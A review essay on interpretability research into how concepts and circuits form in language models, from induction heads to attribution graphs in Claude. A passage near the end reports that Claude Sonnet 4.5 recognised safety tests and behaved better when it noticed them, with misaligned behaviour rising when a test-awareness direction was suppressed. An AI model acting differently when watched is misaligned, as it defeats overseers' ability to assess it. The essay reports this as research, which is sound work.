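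The stepping-stone account has gaps too. Some function-vector heads never had high induction scores. The study used only eight checkpoints for each model. Even when a head changes from an induction head to a function-vector head, this does not show that it had to learn induction first. Accuracy on the tasks began to improve at about the time induction heads appeared, long before function-vector heads were prominent, which fits the conjecture but could have another cause. The researchers suggest removing induction heads during training to see whether function-vector heads still develop, but did not run this experiment.

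### Turning tokens into roles

Function vectors show that a model can encode a task, but not how it infers the task from the examples. *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Yang, Campbell and colleagues, 2025) studies this with patterns of random tokens. A prompt might contain "lamp seven lamp", then "grey actor grey", then "tin moss". The pattern is ABA, so the next token should be "tin". Under the other rule, ABB, it should be "moss". The words have no useful relation to one another, so the model must rely on which positions match. With two examples in the prompt, Llama-3.1-70B was right 95 per cent of the time.

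The team proposes that the model finds the answer in three stages. In early layers, "symbol abstraction heads" at the second "lamp" attend to the first one. They copy mostly its place in the example rather than its identity, so the stream now encodes that this token has role A. In middle layers, "symbolic induction heads" at the end of the prompt attend to the last token of each completed example, collect its role, and predict that role A comes next. In later layers, "retrieval heads" use this prediction to find the token with role A in the unfinished example, "tin", and copy it to the output.

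To test the first two stages, the researchers used pairs of prompts in which the same token had different roles. Both "lamp seven lamp" and "seven lamp lamp" end in "lamp", but it has role A in the first and role B in the second. If a head encodes the role, copying its output from the second kind of prompt into the first should shift the model's answer from "tin" to "moss". Copying had this effect for heads in early layers at the end of each example, and for heads in middle layers at the end of the prompt. To test the third stage, the researchers kept the rule the same and swapped the tokens, and they found a later set of heads that carried the particular token.

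Removing the highest-scoring heads of any of the three kinds quickly reduced the probability of the correct answer to zero. Removing low-scoring or random heads did the same only when nearly all of them were removed. A predictor trained on the outputs of heads in the first two stages to distinguish ABA from ABB on one set of tokens was more than 98 per cent accurate on a different set, so some part of those outputs represents the rule in the same way whatever the tokens are. The outputs also preserve some information about the particular tokens, so these heads are not perfectly abstract.

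All the Gemma-2, Qwen2.5 and Llama-3.1 models tested had the three kinds of head in the expected order. The four GPT-2 models did poorly on the task and had no clear symbol abstraction heads. The same three stages appeared when models continued letter strings with the next or previous letter of the alphabet, and when they completed analogies based on synonyms or antonyms. For the verbal analogies, however, different relations often depended on different heads, so the models don't have a single set of heads for all abstract relations.

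Examples in the prompt seem to strengthen this circuit more than they create it. In *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit*, Wessel found the circuit in three model families, even when prompts had too few examples for high accuracy. The causal contribution of individual heads grew by up to eight times between one example and ten. Copying activations from prompts with more examples into prompts with only one raised accuracy from 17 to 88 per cent. When a prompt had no examples, adding a function vector largely replaced the second stage and raised accuracy to as much as 86 per cent.

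### Evidence that copying grows into abstraction

In Llama-3.1-70B, a head's score for symbolic induction was almost unrelated to its score for literal induction (correlation 0.11), although the name "symbolic induction head" suggests a more abstract form of the copying circuit. The symbolic induction score correlated strongly with the function-vector score (0.86), so Yang and colleagues conclude that symbolic induction heads and function-vector heads are essentially the same.

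Together with the Pythia results, this suggests a path from copying to abstraction. Some heads first learn literal induction, then lose it as they begin to carry information about the task, and the heads that carry this information work with roles. A low correlation in the finished model is compatible with this path, because a head that no longer copies would no longer score highly on copying. But the evidence for these steps comes from different models and tasks. The training evidence is from Pythia and the evidence for roles is from finished models, so neither study followed a single head from matching tokens to matching roles.

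### Training data that favour roles

*What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?* (Li and Webb, 2026) gets closer to the cause by changing the training data. Li and Webb trained transformers from scratch on ABA and ABB patterns, where each sequence contained one complete example followed by the first two tokens of another. To measure whether a model used roles, they calculated the average difference between its activations for the two rules at the third token of the complete example. They then added this difference to new prompts and counted how often the model switched to the answer required by the other rule, which they call the flip rate.

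| What the team varied | Less diverse data | Flip rate | More diverse data | Flip rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training examples | 200 | near 0% | 100,000 | 100% |
| Vocabulary | 50 tokens | 0% | 500 tokens or more | close to 100% |
| Rules, with 100 tokens | 2 | 5% | 10 | 95% |
| Tokens that always had the same role | all | near 0% | none | 98% |

The models trained on 200 examples had failed to generalise. The other low scores are more informative, because those models correctly completed new patterns that resembled the training data. If every token always had the same role in training, a model could learn each token's role without comparing positions. When the team reversed those roles in a test, models with a vocabulary of 100 tokens failed, while models with larger vocabularies still answered correctly.

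Vocabulary size probably matters so much because it determines how many different examples are possible. Fifty tokens can form only 4,900 different ABA and ABB examples, so each would appear about 400 times in two million training prompts, often enough to memorise. Ten thousand tokens can form about 200 million examples, most of which the model would never see, so the only practical way to lower the loss is to learn a general comparison between positions.

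With more training, models with small vocabularies also changed their method. With 50 tokens, the full-sized model's flip rate rose only after about 6.5 times as many steps as it had needed to solve the task. Li and Webb compare this with grokking. The network for modular addition had needed weight decay to generalise. Li and Webb used none, but they did use dropout, which randomly switches off activations during training and may have a similar effect. A much smaller transformer, with half a million parameters, had a flip rate of 96 per cent as soon as it solved the task. Li and Webb think it lacked the capacity for the solution based on particular tokens.

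The full-sized model developed symbol abstraction heads when trained on suitable data. The smallest GPT-2 has the same design but did not show clear symbol abstraction heads after ordinary pre-training, so its size alone cannot explain that result. *Emergence of symbolic abstraction heads for in-context learning in large language models* (2025) reports that two layers are enough to learn and apply an abstract template.

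These experiments identify properties of the data that lead a model to use roles, but they do not show how literal matching could turn into matching by role. The models learned only the first of the three stages found in large models, and they applied the rule by rotating the residual stream instead of using symbolic induction and retrieval heads. Li and Webb suspect that more varied or uncertain rules would produce the missing heads, but they did not test the relation to the induction-head phase. They also did not trace the gradient the way Rofin and colleagues did for Othello discs, so the signal that favours roles over tokens is still inferred from the final results.

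One of their results suggests that copying does not have to come first. A network that took in the whole sequence at once reached a flip rate of 100 per cent in all five training runs, and it had no attention heads, so it could not have started with induction heads. However, five-token sequences are far simpler than ordinary text, and a language model may still build on induction heads it already has.

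## Following concepts through the checkpoints of pre-training

Researchers who train small models on invented patterns can choose every sequence the model sees, but when they study a real language model they usually have to work from the checkpoints its developers saved. Pythia has 154 checkpoints for each model, 11 from the first 512 steps and then one every 1,000 steps. Each step covers about 2.1 million tokens, so by step 1,000 a model has been trained on about 2 billion of the 300 billion tokens in the full run. Several teams have used checkpoints like these to find out when concepts form, and one has altered the training text to see what makes particular attention heads form earlier or later.

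### One feature across many checkpoints

A researcher who trains a separate sparse autoencoder on each checkpoint gets a separate dictionary each time, with no simple way to match the features. A crosscoder learns one dictionary for all the checkpoints. For each token in a text, it reads the activations from every checkpoint and computes a single list of feature activities from them. It then reconstructs each checkpoint's activations separately:

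activations at checkpoint t ≈ sum over features of (activity × direction at checkpoint t) + constant

Suppose a feature has an activity of 2 at the word "keys", and its direction has length 0 at step 512, 0.3 at step 1,000 and 1.5 at step 10,000. The feature then adds nothing to the reconstruction at step 512, a vector of length 0.6 at step 1,000 and one of length 3 at step 10,000. Training penalises every contribution, so a direction stays short at checkpoints where it does not improve the reconstruction. Its length therefore indicates how strong the feature is at each checkpoint.

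Ge, Shu and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-Training*, applied this method to the middle layers of Pythia-160M and Pythia-6.9B. They used 32 checkpoints, including all 20 from before step 10,000. To check that the length of a feature's direction measures the feature's strength, they trained linear probes on each checkpoint to predict when the feature was active. Probes tended to have smaller errors for features with longer directions, with an average correlation of −0.87 between length and error.

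Most features followed one of two patterns. Some existed in the randomly initialised network, weakened and recovered around step 128, then slowly faded. Others began to form around step 1,000, and most of these lasted for more than 60 per cent of the checkpoints. A typical feature's direction also changed sharply around step 1,000, becoming nearly perpendicular to its earlier direction, and then rotated only gradually.

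More complex features tended to arrive later, but the relationship was weak. A language model rated the complexity of 100 randomly chosen features on a scale from 1 (a single word) to 5 (a theme that connects varied contexts). The ratings correlated at 0.31 with the step at which each feature was strongest, so timing accounts for only about a tenth of the variation. The order was clearer for a few familiar types in Pythia-6.9B. Features that respond to the previous token appeared between steps 1,000 and 5,000, while induction features, which help to continue a repeated pattern, mostly appeared between steps 10,000 and 100,000. Induction heads form much earlier, within the first 5 billion tokens or about 2,400 steps, so the step at which an induction feature appears does not show when the model learned to copy.

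The loss falls fastest before most of these features exist. Ge and colleagues compared the model's predictions during this period with how often each token occurs overall and how often it follows the token before it. The predictions quickly approached both frequencies, and the loss neared the lowest value possible using those frequencies alone. The team therefore proposes that training has a statistical learning phase followed by a feature learning phase.

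As further evidence, they measured how many dimensions the features take up. A feature perpendicular to all the others counts as one dimension, and two identical features count as half each. The total fell and then rose around the turning point, reaching about 70 per cent of the available dimensions in Pythia-160M. The team interprets this to mean that the initial features are squeezed together to make room for new ones.

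### From word fragments to grammar

*Crosscoding Through Time* (Bayazit, Mueller and Bosselut, 2025) looked for the features that matter for subject-verb agreement. The team trained crosscoders on two or three checkpoints at a time, choosing points where a model's accuracy or activations changed markedly. In Pythia-1B, accuracy rose from near chance after 128 million tokens to more than 90 per cent after 4 billion. For each feature, the team used gradients to estimate how much removing it would shift probability away from the correct verb, then expressed the effect at each checkpoint as a share of the total across those checkpoints.

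| What the feature responds to | 1 billion tokens | 4 billion | 286 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| The fragment "-ans", as in "vans" | 0.53 | 0.33 | 0.15 |
| The singular noun "woman" | 0.55 | 0.10 | 0.34 |
| Plural nouns for people | 0.02 | 0.68 | 0.30 |
| Nouns formed from verbs, such as "reactions" | 0.00 | 0.18 | 0.82 |
| Prepositions | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.99 |

Features for fragments and single words tended to matter early, and those for grammatical classes later. Accuracy hardly changed after 4 billion tokens, but training kept replacing the features it depended on. The shares compare only three moments, so they cannot date a feature precisely or measure its total effect. The researchers labelled the features by reading examples themselves, a method they acknowledge is partly subjective.

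BLOOM, a multilingual model with about a billion parameters, showed a similar shift across languages. After 6 billion tokens, it had a feature for main verbs that worked only in English. Between 55 billion and 341 billion tokens, the model's accuracy on agreement stayed about the same, but the languages came to share more of their ten most important features. Hindi and Arabic shared fewer than the languages written in Latin script, and most of Hindi's overlap came from features for punctuation. A feature for relative pronouns in five languages, including Arabic and English, mattered about equally at all three checkpoints, so not every shared feature replaced separate ones.

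### Similar timing in models of different sizes

An earlier study, *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* (Tigges, Hanna and colleagues, 2024), found that circuits form after similar amounts of training in models of very different sizes. It extracted circuits from Pythia models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters. One of its four tasks was to continue "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". Attention heads that copy the correct name appeared after 2 to 8 billion tokens of training, when the models learned the task or just before. Above a certain size, larger models did not learn sooner, and those with 6.9 and 12 billion parameters learned this task more slowly than those with 410 million to 2.8 billion.

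The heads kept changing after the circuit formed. In Pythia-160M, one head in layer 4 began to copy names after about 4 billion tokens and abruptly stopped after 30 billion, while other heads took over. The steps of the computation stayed much the same, as far as Tigges and colleagues could measure. The circuits differed slightly between model sizes, since the larger models used a type of head for detecting repeated names that Pythia-160M did not. The four tasks were simple enough for small models, and they warn that harder tasks may allow more varied solutions.

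The Pythia models all learn from the same text, which alone could explain the similar timing. Tigges and colleagues suggest that models first learn the skills the data require most often. Later work has compared more models, though it has measured behaviour instead of circuits. *Tracing Morphology, Semantics, and Divergence in Language Acquisition* (2026) reports that Pythia models start learning correct word forms before 100 million tokens and level off after 1 to 10 billion, when they prefer the correct form by a factor of roughly 30 to 35. OLMo3 reaches a similar plateau, but its earliest public checkpoints come too late to show when the learning began. *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale* (2025) also covers GPT-2 models trained on a different collection of web text, so the similarity in behaviour is not limited to Pythia.

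### When the loss is sensitive to a concept

Crosscoders and circuits show what a checkpoint contains, but not whether the training objective is acting on it. Wang and colleagues address this with Concept Energy, a measure that uses the gradient of the loss with respect to the activations. This gradient shows how the loss would change if the residual stream moved slightly in each direction. It differs from the parameter gradient, which Rofin and colleagues split into three parts for Othello.

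The team first trains a probe for a concept at each layer and checkpoint. The probe's weights define a subspace, a small set of directions that carry the concept. For parts of speech this has 15 directions, out of 2,048 dimensions in Pythia-1B. A random subspace of that size would contain 0.73 per cent of the squared gradient on average. Suppose the concept's subspace contains 2.93 per cent, which is four times as much:

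engagement = log₂(2.93 / 0.73) ≈ 2

To allow for memorised labels, the team repeats the calculation with a probe trained on a control task. If the control subspace contains 1.46 per cent of the squared gradient, its engagement is 1, and

Concept Energy = 2 − 1 = 1

A value of 1 means that the gradient is twice as concentrated on the concept's directions as on the control's, and a value of 0 means that it is equally concentrated on both.

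Wang and colleagues measured 12 concepts at 19 checkpoints of Pythia-410M and Pythia-1B. Five were word statistics, such as how common a token is; four were grammatical; and three were semantic, such as the category of a noun. Concept Energy stayed near zero for most concepts during the first 32 steps. From step 64, it was positive in 87 per cent of measurements for Pythia-410M and 90 per cent for Pythia-1B. It mostly peaked between steps 64 and 1,000 for the grammatical and semantic concepts.

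The team then compared the timing of the first clear peak in the energy curve with that of the steepest rise in the probe's score. They treated the two as simultaneous if they were less than half a checkpoint interval apart. The table shows how many concepts had the peak before, at the same time as, or after the steepest rise. It also shows the counts for two other ways of dating the energy curve.

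| Event on the energy curve | Pythia-410M: before / same / after | Pythia-1B: before / same / after |
|---|---|---|
| First clear peak | 11 / 1 / 0 | 9 / 2 / 1 |
| Highest peak | 8 / 2 / 2 | 7 / 3 / 2 |
| Half the total area reached | 4 / 5 / 3 | 4 / 5 / 3 |

The first peak usually comes early, but the order is much less consistent when the date is based on the whole curve. Wang and colleagues chose the first peak because their hypothesis concerns when the loss first engages with a concept. Their finding therefore concerns the start of that engagement and does not show that most of it happens before the probe improves.

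About 45 per cent of the curves for individual layers had more than one peak. In layer 3 of Pythia-1B, for example, the energy for token frequency peaked early, dropped and then climbed again. Probe scores usually rise and level off, so they would not reveal these repeated peaks. The team suggests that concepts may need continual reinforcement, or that models learn them at several points in training. Later layers could also cause a new peak if they start to use the same directions differently, because the gradient at an activation depends on everything the model computes from it.

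The results for token frequency fit the statistical phase that Ge and colleagues proposed. The models' predictions came closest to plain token frequencies at step 256 in Pythia-410M and step 128 in Pythia-1B, then moved away. Probes could still read token frequency from the activations long afterwards, so the models kept the information after they had stopped predicting mainly from it.

### Outputs that lag behind the activations

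For subject-verb agreement in Pythia-410M, Concept Energy peaked around step 360, about when the probe improved fastest but long before the model's own accuracy did. One possible reason for such delays is that the model must also learn its readout, the stored token vectors that turn the final residual stream into scores. *Learning to Read Out* (He, Shen and colleagues, 2026) shows that at step 1,000, Pythia-1B favours "is" after "The keys to the cabinet", but applying the finished model's readout to the same activations switches the preference to "are".

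In Pythia-6.9B, a probe could tell almost perfectly whether the subject was singular or plural by step 512, when the model's choice of verb was still at chance. But readouts from other intermediate checkpoints did no better on those activations, so a slow readout cannot fully explain the delay. The activations also had to change until the number information lay along directions that a readout could use. For predicting text in general, the readout clearly did lag, since the step-1,000 readout lowered the loss on Pythia-1B's step-256 activations by 1.50 nats.

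He and colleagues then trained three models with 31 million parameters that differed only in how fast the readout learned. Each fourfold increase in the readout's learning rate halved the median step at which its features peaked, from 128 to 64 to 32. A faster-learning readout also closed the gap between probes and outputs sooner, yet the final losses differed by no more than 0.06 nats. A training setting can therefore change when an ability becomes visible without much affecting the finished model. They ran each setting only once, in models where the readout holds 42 per cent of the parameters, compared with about 10 per cent in Pythia-1B.

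In the Pythia models, the readout changed most between steps 512 and 1,600, around when most of Ge and colleagues' features begin to form. Warm-up, the initial increase in the learning rate, also ends in this window, at step 1,430. Halving the warm-up in a 31-million-parameter model did not shift the readout's timing, but He and colleagues did not test whether it shifts the timing of the features in the middle layers.

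### How the dictionary shapes what seems to emerge

A crosscoder's results depend on which checkpoints it receives. When He and colleagues trained one on the readout's weights, it classified 24 per cent of features in Pythia-1B as peaking early and then decaying. When they left out the checkpoints before step 256, the share fell to 0.02 per cent. The shares also changed with dictionary size and penalty strength.

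The penalty can also make an old concept look new. *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (Minder, Dumas et al., 2025) compared Gemma 2 2B before and after chat tuning. A feature seems to come from tuning when its direction has length zero in the original model. The usual penalty grows in proportion to that length, so it can shrink the direction to zero when the feature is only weak there. The crosscoder may also rebuild the same concept in the original model from a combination of other features.

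Minder and colleagues checked how well each apparently new feature explained the original model's activations, and found that most of the 3,176 features showed one or both of these errors. A crosscoder that keeps only the largest contributions, without penalising length, largely avoided them. Bayazit and colleagues used the proportional penalty, so some of the features they assign to one checkpoint may have existed more weakly at another. Estimating each feature's effect, as they did, does not solve this, because a direction of length zero also has no effect. Ge and colleagues used a penalty that levels off for large contributions, which should reduce the shrinkage.

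The features an autoencoder learns also depend on its random seed. When Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained autoencoders with about 131,000 features on Llama 3 8B and changed only the seed, just 30 per cent of the features recurred. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, found that the recurring features carry most of the information needed for reconstruction and prediction. The others mostly respond to rare surface forms, and seem to be different ways of dividing up reproducible subspaces. If crosscoders behave similarly, we should be able to date the emergence of a group of related features more reliably than that of any single feature in it.

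A dictionary that reconstructs activations well may also track much that hardly affects the model's output. In *When Do Concepts Become Functionally Sufficient During Language-Model Training?*, Bernas, Chevalier and colleagues (2026) split the activations of seven models into components by four standard methods, at eight checkpoints each. They then looked for a small selection of components that would preserve either the activations or the model's predictions. The median selection kept 73 per cent of the available components when preserving activations but only 6.6 per cent when preserving predictions, which lowered accuracy by 0.8 percentage points. The percentages depend on the penalty the team chose, but they suggest that many changes in a dictionary may not reflect changes in what the model uses.

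### Tracing heads to training documents

We cannot infer what caused a concept from when it appears in training. If researchers find a feature for plural nouns at an earlier checkpoint than one for prepositional phrases, the model may need the first to learn the second. Plural nouns may also be more common in the text, easier to learn, or easier for the tool to detect. Comparing Pythia models cannot separate these possibilities, because the models learn from the same data.

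*On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models* (2025) counts how often the subjects and objects of factual relations appear together in OLMo's training text. Public tools can reconstruct the exact batches of that text. A relation was likely to have a good linear representation once its subjects and objects had appeared together often enough on average, even early in pre-training. This suggests that the frequency of these co-occurrences matters more than the stage of training, but the evidence is a correlation, and frequent relations may differ from rare ones in other ways.

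Chen, Luo and Pan (2026), in *Mechanistic Data Attribution*, altered the training text. They first estimated how much each training sample contributed to a particular attention head:

influence = (change in the head's parameters if the sample had more weight) × (effect of that change on the head's score)

An induction head's score measures how strongly it attends to the token that followed an earlier occurrence of the current token. A sample's estimated influence on this score depends partly on the sample's gradient, adjusted for the approximate curvature of the loss around the current parameters. The most influential samples were highly repetitive and included XML, LaTeX, database rows and nonsense strings. This fits the hypothesis in *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining* that induction heads need repeated pairs of tokens.

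The team then retrained Pythia models with 14 to 160 million parameters through the period when the heads form, keeping the original data order and random seeds. Blocking the gradients from the most influential samples, at most 10 per cent of the total, delayed or weakened induction heads and previous-token heads. Repeating those samples made the heads form sooner. Doing the same with random samples had almost no effect.

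But the heads eventually reached similar strength in all the models. The induction score still rose when the team blocked 95 per cent of the samples in the period. Influential samples were also spread evenly through training instead of clustering around the transition. So the repetitive documents affect how fast the heads form, but no small set of them is necessary. Chen and colleagues conclude that the heads arise from the training text as a whole.

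In-context learning, measured by how much loss falls later in a text, improved or worsened along with the induction heads. This is stronger evidence for a causal link than the matching timing Olsson and colleagues reported. It is not conclusive, because removing repetitive text could also harm in-context learning in another way, and the team acknowledges that there may be hidden confounders.

The findings also carried over, to some extent, from a smaller model to a larger one. The team generated synthetic text from patterns influential in the 14-million-parameter model. Adding this text to the training of the 160-million-parameter model raised its induction score from 0.508 to 0.558, while text based on the larger model's own influential samples raised it only to 0.521.

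Chen and colleagues give only preliminary examples for sparse autoencoder features. They also trace influential samples in OLMo-2 models with up to 7 billion parameters, but do not retrain those models. *Symbolic Mechanistic Data Attribution* (2026) applies a similar method to groups of features involved in refusing requests, but studies fine-tuning instead of pre-training.

The crosscoder and Concept Energy studies left the pre-training text unchanged. To find out why a plural feature forms, researchers could train two models from the same starting parameters on the same documents in the same order, but randomly make each verb singular or plural in one model's text. If the feature formed at the same point in training in both models, subject-verb agreement could not be the main reason for it, and other uses of number, such as choosing between "it" and "they", would be more likely causes.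 If the feature formed later in the model trained on the altered text, or not at all, that would be direct evidence that predicting verbs helps produce it.

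## Concepts traced inside finished large models

Companies that build the largest language models rarely release their training text or checkpoints, so researchers can usually examine only the finished network. These researchers have learned a good deal about which concepts the models represent and how the models use them, but very little about why training produced those concepts.

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) compares studying language models to biology, because a simple training algorithm produces complicated mechanisms just as the simple principles of evolution produce intricate organisms. The team traced some of these mechanisms in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model that Anthropic released in October 2024.

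### How an attribution graph works

Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". It might identify the state as Texas and then retrieve the capital, or it might have memorised a similar sentence, and the output would be the same either way.

To tell the two apart, the team drew an attribution graph, a diagram of the features that contribute to one output and how they influence one another. The companion paper *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) describes the method and applies it to an 18-layer model. The researchers first train a second network, a cross-layer transcoder, to reproduce the output of the model's feed-forward layers using only a few active features at a time. Unlike a sparse autoencoder, which rewrites the activations at one place, a transcoder replaces a step of the computation, so researchers can follow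 how one feature leads to another. The transcoder for Claude had 30 million features.

The replacement is imperfect. For each prompt, the researchers add correction terms, called error nodes, to make up the difference between the transcoder's output and the original. They can't interpret these terms, but including them shows how much of the computation the features miss. They also copy the model's attention patterns for that prompt and hold them fixed. One feature's direct effect on a later feature is then proportional to its activity:

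contribution of A to B = activity of A × strength of the connection from A to B

Suppose a feature for Texas has an activity of 2, and its connection to a feature that promotes the word "Austin" has a strength of 0.3. The Texas feature then contributes 2 × 0.3 = 0.6 to the "Austin" feature. The researchers calculate such contributions throughout the network, discard those that hardly affect the output, and manually group features with related meanings.

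In the graph for the Dallas prompt, features for "Dallas" activated features for "Texas", while features for "capital" activated others that promote naming a capital. Both paths led to features that promote "Austin". The graph also contained a shortcut that bypassed Texas.

Because the graph describes the replacement, the team tested the graph's account on Claude itself. When they suppressed the "Dallas" features, the "Texas" features weakened, the features for naming a capital hardly changed, and Claude named other state capitals. When they suppressed the features for naming a capital, Claude gave answers that were not capitals. They also ran the same prompt with "Oakland" in place of "Dallas" to find features for California. When they activated these in the original prompt and suppressed the "Texas" features, Claude answered "Sacramento". Some swaps involving places other than US states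 worked only when the team activated the new features more strongly.

The change to "Sacramento" is good evidence that Claude uses the state as an intermediate step. Some of the other checks are weaker evidence. During an intervention, Lindsey and colleagues fix the activations up to a chosen layer at the values the change implies, which guarantees that features before that layer behave as the graph predicts. They therefore give most weight to changes in the model's answers.

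The researchers estimate that the method gives satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they have tried. The published examples come from that quarter, and even for these, the graphs capture only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms. The Dallas graph shows that Claude can answer this kind of question in two steps, but not how often it does so.

### The opposite of "small" in three languages

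The team also asked Claude for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese. The three graphs were similar. Each had features for smallness and for opposites that worked across languages, along with features that tracked the language of the prompt. Of the 27 features in the multilingual groups, 20 were active on all three prompts, but only ten influenced the answer enough to appear in all three simplified graphs.

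The researchers could change the three parts of the computation separately. When they replaced the features for opposites with features for synonyms, taken from an English prompt, Claude gave a synonym in the language of each question. When they replaced the features for small size with features for heat, Claude gave the opposite of "hot" in each language. When they replaced the language features, Claude answered the same question in a different language.

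These results show that Claude uses the shared features, but the experimental conditions were not entirely normal. For the synonym swap, the team activated the new features at six times their normal strength, and the swap began to take effect only at about four times. The graphs also leave out an important step, because features for opposites seem to act on the idea of largeness partly by changing where attention heads attend, and the method holds attention patterns fixed.

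Features for "large" often had stronger direct effects on the English words "large" and "big" than on their French or Chinese equivalents. Lindsey and colleagues conclude that the representations are multilingual, with English as the default output.

To find out how common shared features are, the team collected paragraphs on many subjects and translated them into French and Chinese. For each layer, they calculated

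overlap = features active in both versions / features active in either version

If 60 features are active in both the English and French versions, and 100 are active in at least one, the overlap is 0.6. As a baseline, the team calculated the same ratio for unrelated paragraphs in the two languages. The overlap was greatest in the middle layers and low in the first and last, which deal more with the words of a particular language.

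Claude 3.5 Haiku shared more features across languages than a smaller model. The difference was especially large for English and Chinese and for French and Chinese, pairs with no common alphabet. This fits the idea that larger models form more general concepts, but comparing two models cannot separate the effect of size from that of other differences. The amount of training may also matter, since languages came to share more of their important features during BLOOM's pre-training, while its size stayed the same.

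### A rhyme chosen in advance

Features in Claude can also represent a word the model has not yet written. The team gave Claude the first line of a couplet, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and it continued with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the line break, before Claude had written any of the second line.

When the researchers suppressed those features and activated one for "green", the final word changed, but only if they intervened at the line break. Suppressing "rabbit" also changed words in the middle of the line, which then led up to "habit" instead. In a random sample of 25 other poems, they inserted features for "rabbit" or "green", and Claude ended the line with the corresponding word 70 per cent of the time.

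They found features for a planned word in only about half the poems they examined. The transcoder may have missed such features in the rest, or Claude may not always plan. Among the open models Ma and Rui tested, intervening at the line break changed the rhyme only in Gemma-3-27B. The two teams used different methods, so it isn't clear why Claude seems to plan more often than most of the open models.

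An attribution graph cannot show how the planning developed. During pre-training, the loss on the rhyming word could have shaped the activations at the line break through pre-caching. The same features could also have developed because they help predict the first few words of the next line. Or the planning could have developed in later training, when a developer may reward a whole answer and so directly favour lines that end well.

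### Concepts a model is likely to put into words

Researchers have to trace graphs one prompt at a time. In July 2026, a team at Anthropic introduced the Jacobian lens, a quicker way to list concepts active inside a model. It describes an activation by the words that activation tends to make more likely in later output (Bownds, 2026, *Do Language Models Have a Global Workspace?*).

A Jacobian is a table of rates of change. Here it records how much each number in the model's later activations would change if one of the numbers at an earlier layer changed slightly. These rates depend on the text, so the team averages them over a large number of token positions:

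word scores ≈ readout × average Jacobian × activation

Suppose a small push along one direction raises the later score of "Texas" by 0.9 in one text and 0.6 in another, but lowers it by 0.3 in a third. The average effect is an increase of 0.4, so the lens associates that direction with "Texas". If a direction promotes a word in only a few unusual texts, averaging mostly removes the effect. On the Dallas prompt, an ideal lens would list "Texas" at a middle layer, although the next word is "Austin".

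The words that the lens found in Claude often named concepts involved in the model's reasoning, rather than repeating the prompt or predicting the next token. The team calls the set of these representations the J-space and compares it to the global workspace proposed by a neuroscientific theory about the small part of the brain's activity that people can consciously access. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) contrasts a deliberate plan, which a person can describe and reason about, with the automatic control of posture and breathing.

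The lens selects concepts that the model is ready to report, which is only one property of a workspace. The team then tested for others and found that Claude could hold a concept in the J-space when instructed to, use it as an unwritten step in reasoning, and pass it on to many different computations. According to Bownds, the J-space had all five properties the researchers were looking for. These claims are about what the representations do, and they do not settle whether Claude is conscious.

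In *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, the neuroscientists Dehaene and Naccache (2026) found several close similarities between the human workspace and the J-space, which occupies a band of middle layers. While the work was in progress, they discussed it with Jack Lindsey, who co-wrote the Anthropic report, and the report changed partly in response to their questions. Their commentary is therefore an expert reading of the results, not an independent replication.

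Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026) report in *Circuits Updates* that the lens also averages all token positions equally, so positions with very noisy gradients distort the result. In their improved version, the J++ lens, they sort each layer's activations into clusters and fit a separate Jacobian to each cluster. They then combine the Jacobians using learned weights, which mostly discard the clusters that give poor readings. In their tests, this version more reliably revealed the intermediate steps of a model's reasoning. They describe the work as preliminary and have released lenses and a demonstration for the open model Qwen3.6-27B.

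A lens that describes activations in words may miss a concept that has no word of its own. It also cannot show how training first produced a concept, because it measures effects in a finished model, as Rofin and colleagues' measurements on Gemma do. Pre-training might produce a workspace because a concept stored in a form that many later computations can use could lower the loss on many later tokens. But Claude was also trained extensively to answer questions and follow instructions, which could favour concepts that it can report or hold on request. Applying the lens to checkpoints of an open model, before and after tuning, would help to separate these explanations.

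### Why origin is hard to study in large models

The most direct way to study origin is to train a model again with something changed, which is expensive for a large model. The computation needed for training is roughly proportional to the number of parameters times the number of tokens. Compare Pythia-160M, trained on 300 billion tokens, with a model that has 70 billion parameters and is trained on 15 trillion tokens:

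(70 billion / 160 million) × (15 trillion / 300 billion) ≈ 440 × 50 = 22,000

Training the larger model once therefore takes about 22,000 times as much computation. A developer could reduce the computation by repeating only part of the training from a saved checkpoint, much as Chen and colleagues did with Pythia, but would first need to know when the concept forms.

Access to the training run is a separate problem. Anyone can download the finished Llama and Gemma models and intervene on their activations, but their developers have not released the full training text or a series of pre-training checkpoints. Claude's finished parameters are not public either. Pythia and OLMo have public training data and checkpoints, but researchers cannot use them to trace a concept that appears only in more capable models.

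Even with full access, researchers would have to separate the effects of pre-training from those of later training, for example when studying a model's representation of being tested. When Anthropic ran its usual safety tests on Claude Sonnet 4.5, the rate of misaligned behaviour fell to zero. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) explains that the model had become better at recognising tests and was choosing the most ethical action to pass them. Lindsey's team at Anthropic found a direction for being evaluated by comparing activations from a single pair of contrasting prompts. When they subtracted it, the rate of misaligned behaviour rose to about 8 per cent.

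This intervention shows that the representation affected Claude's behaviour, but several stages of training could have produced it. Pre-training text includes descriptions of AI tests, and later training may have exposed the model to tasks that resemble them. Comparing the model before and after tuning would help identify the stage, but Minder and colleagues found that standard crosscoders, which are used for such comparisons, often misidentify features the model already had before tuning as new.

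Researchers can still get clues from the texts in which a feature is active. For example, the Claude feature for adding numbers that end in 6 and 9 also responds to academic citations. One of these cites volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, which was founded in 1960, so adding 36 to 1959 gives the publication year, 1995. When Lindsey and colleagues replaced this feature with one for adding two numbers that end in 9, Claude predicted 1998 instead.

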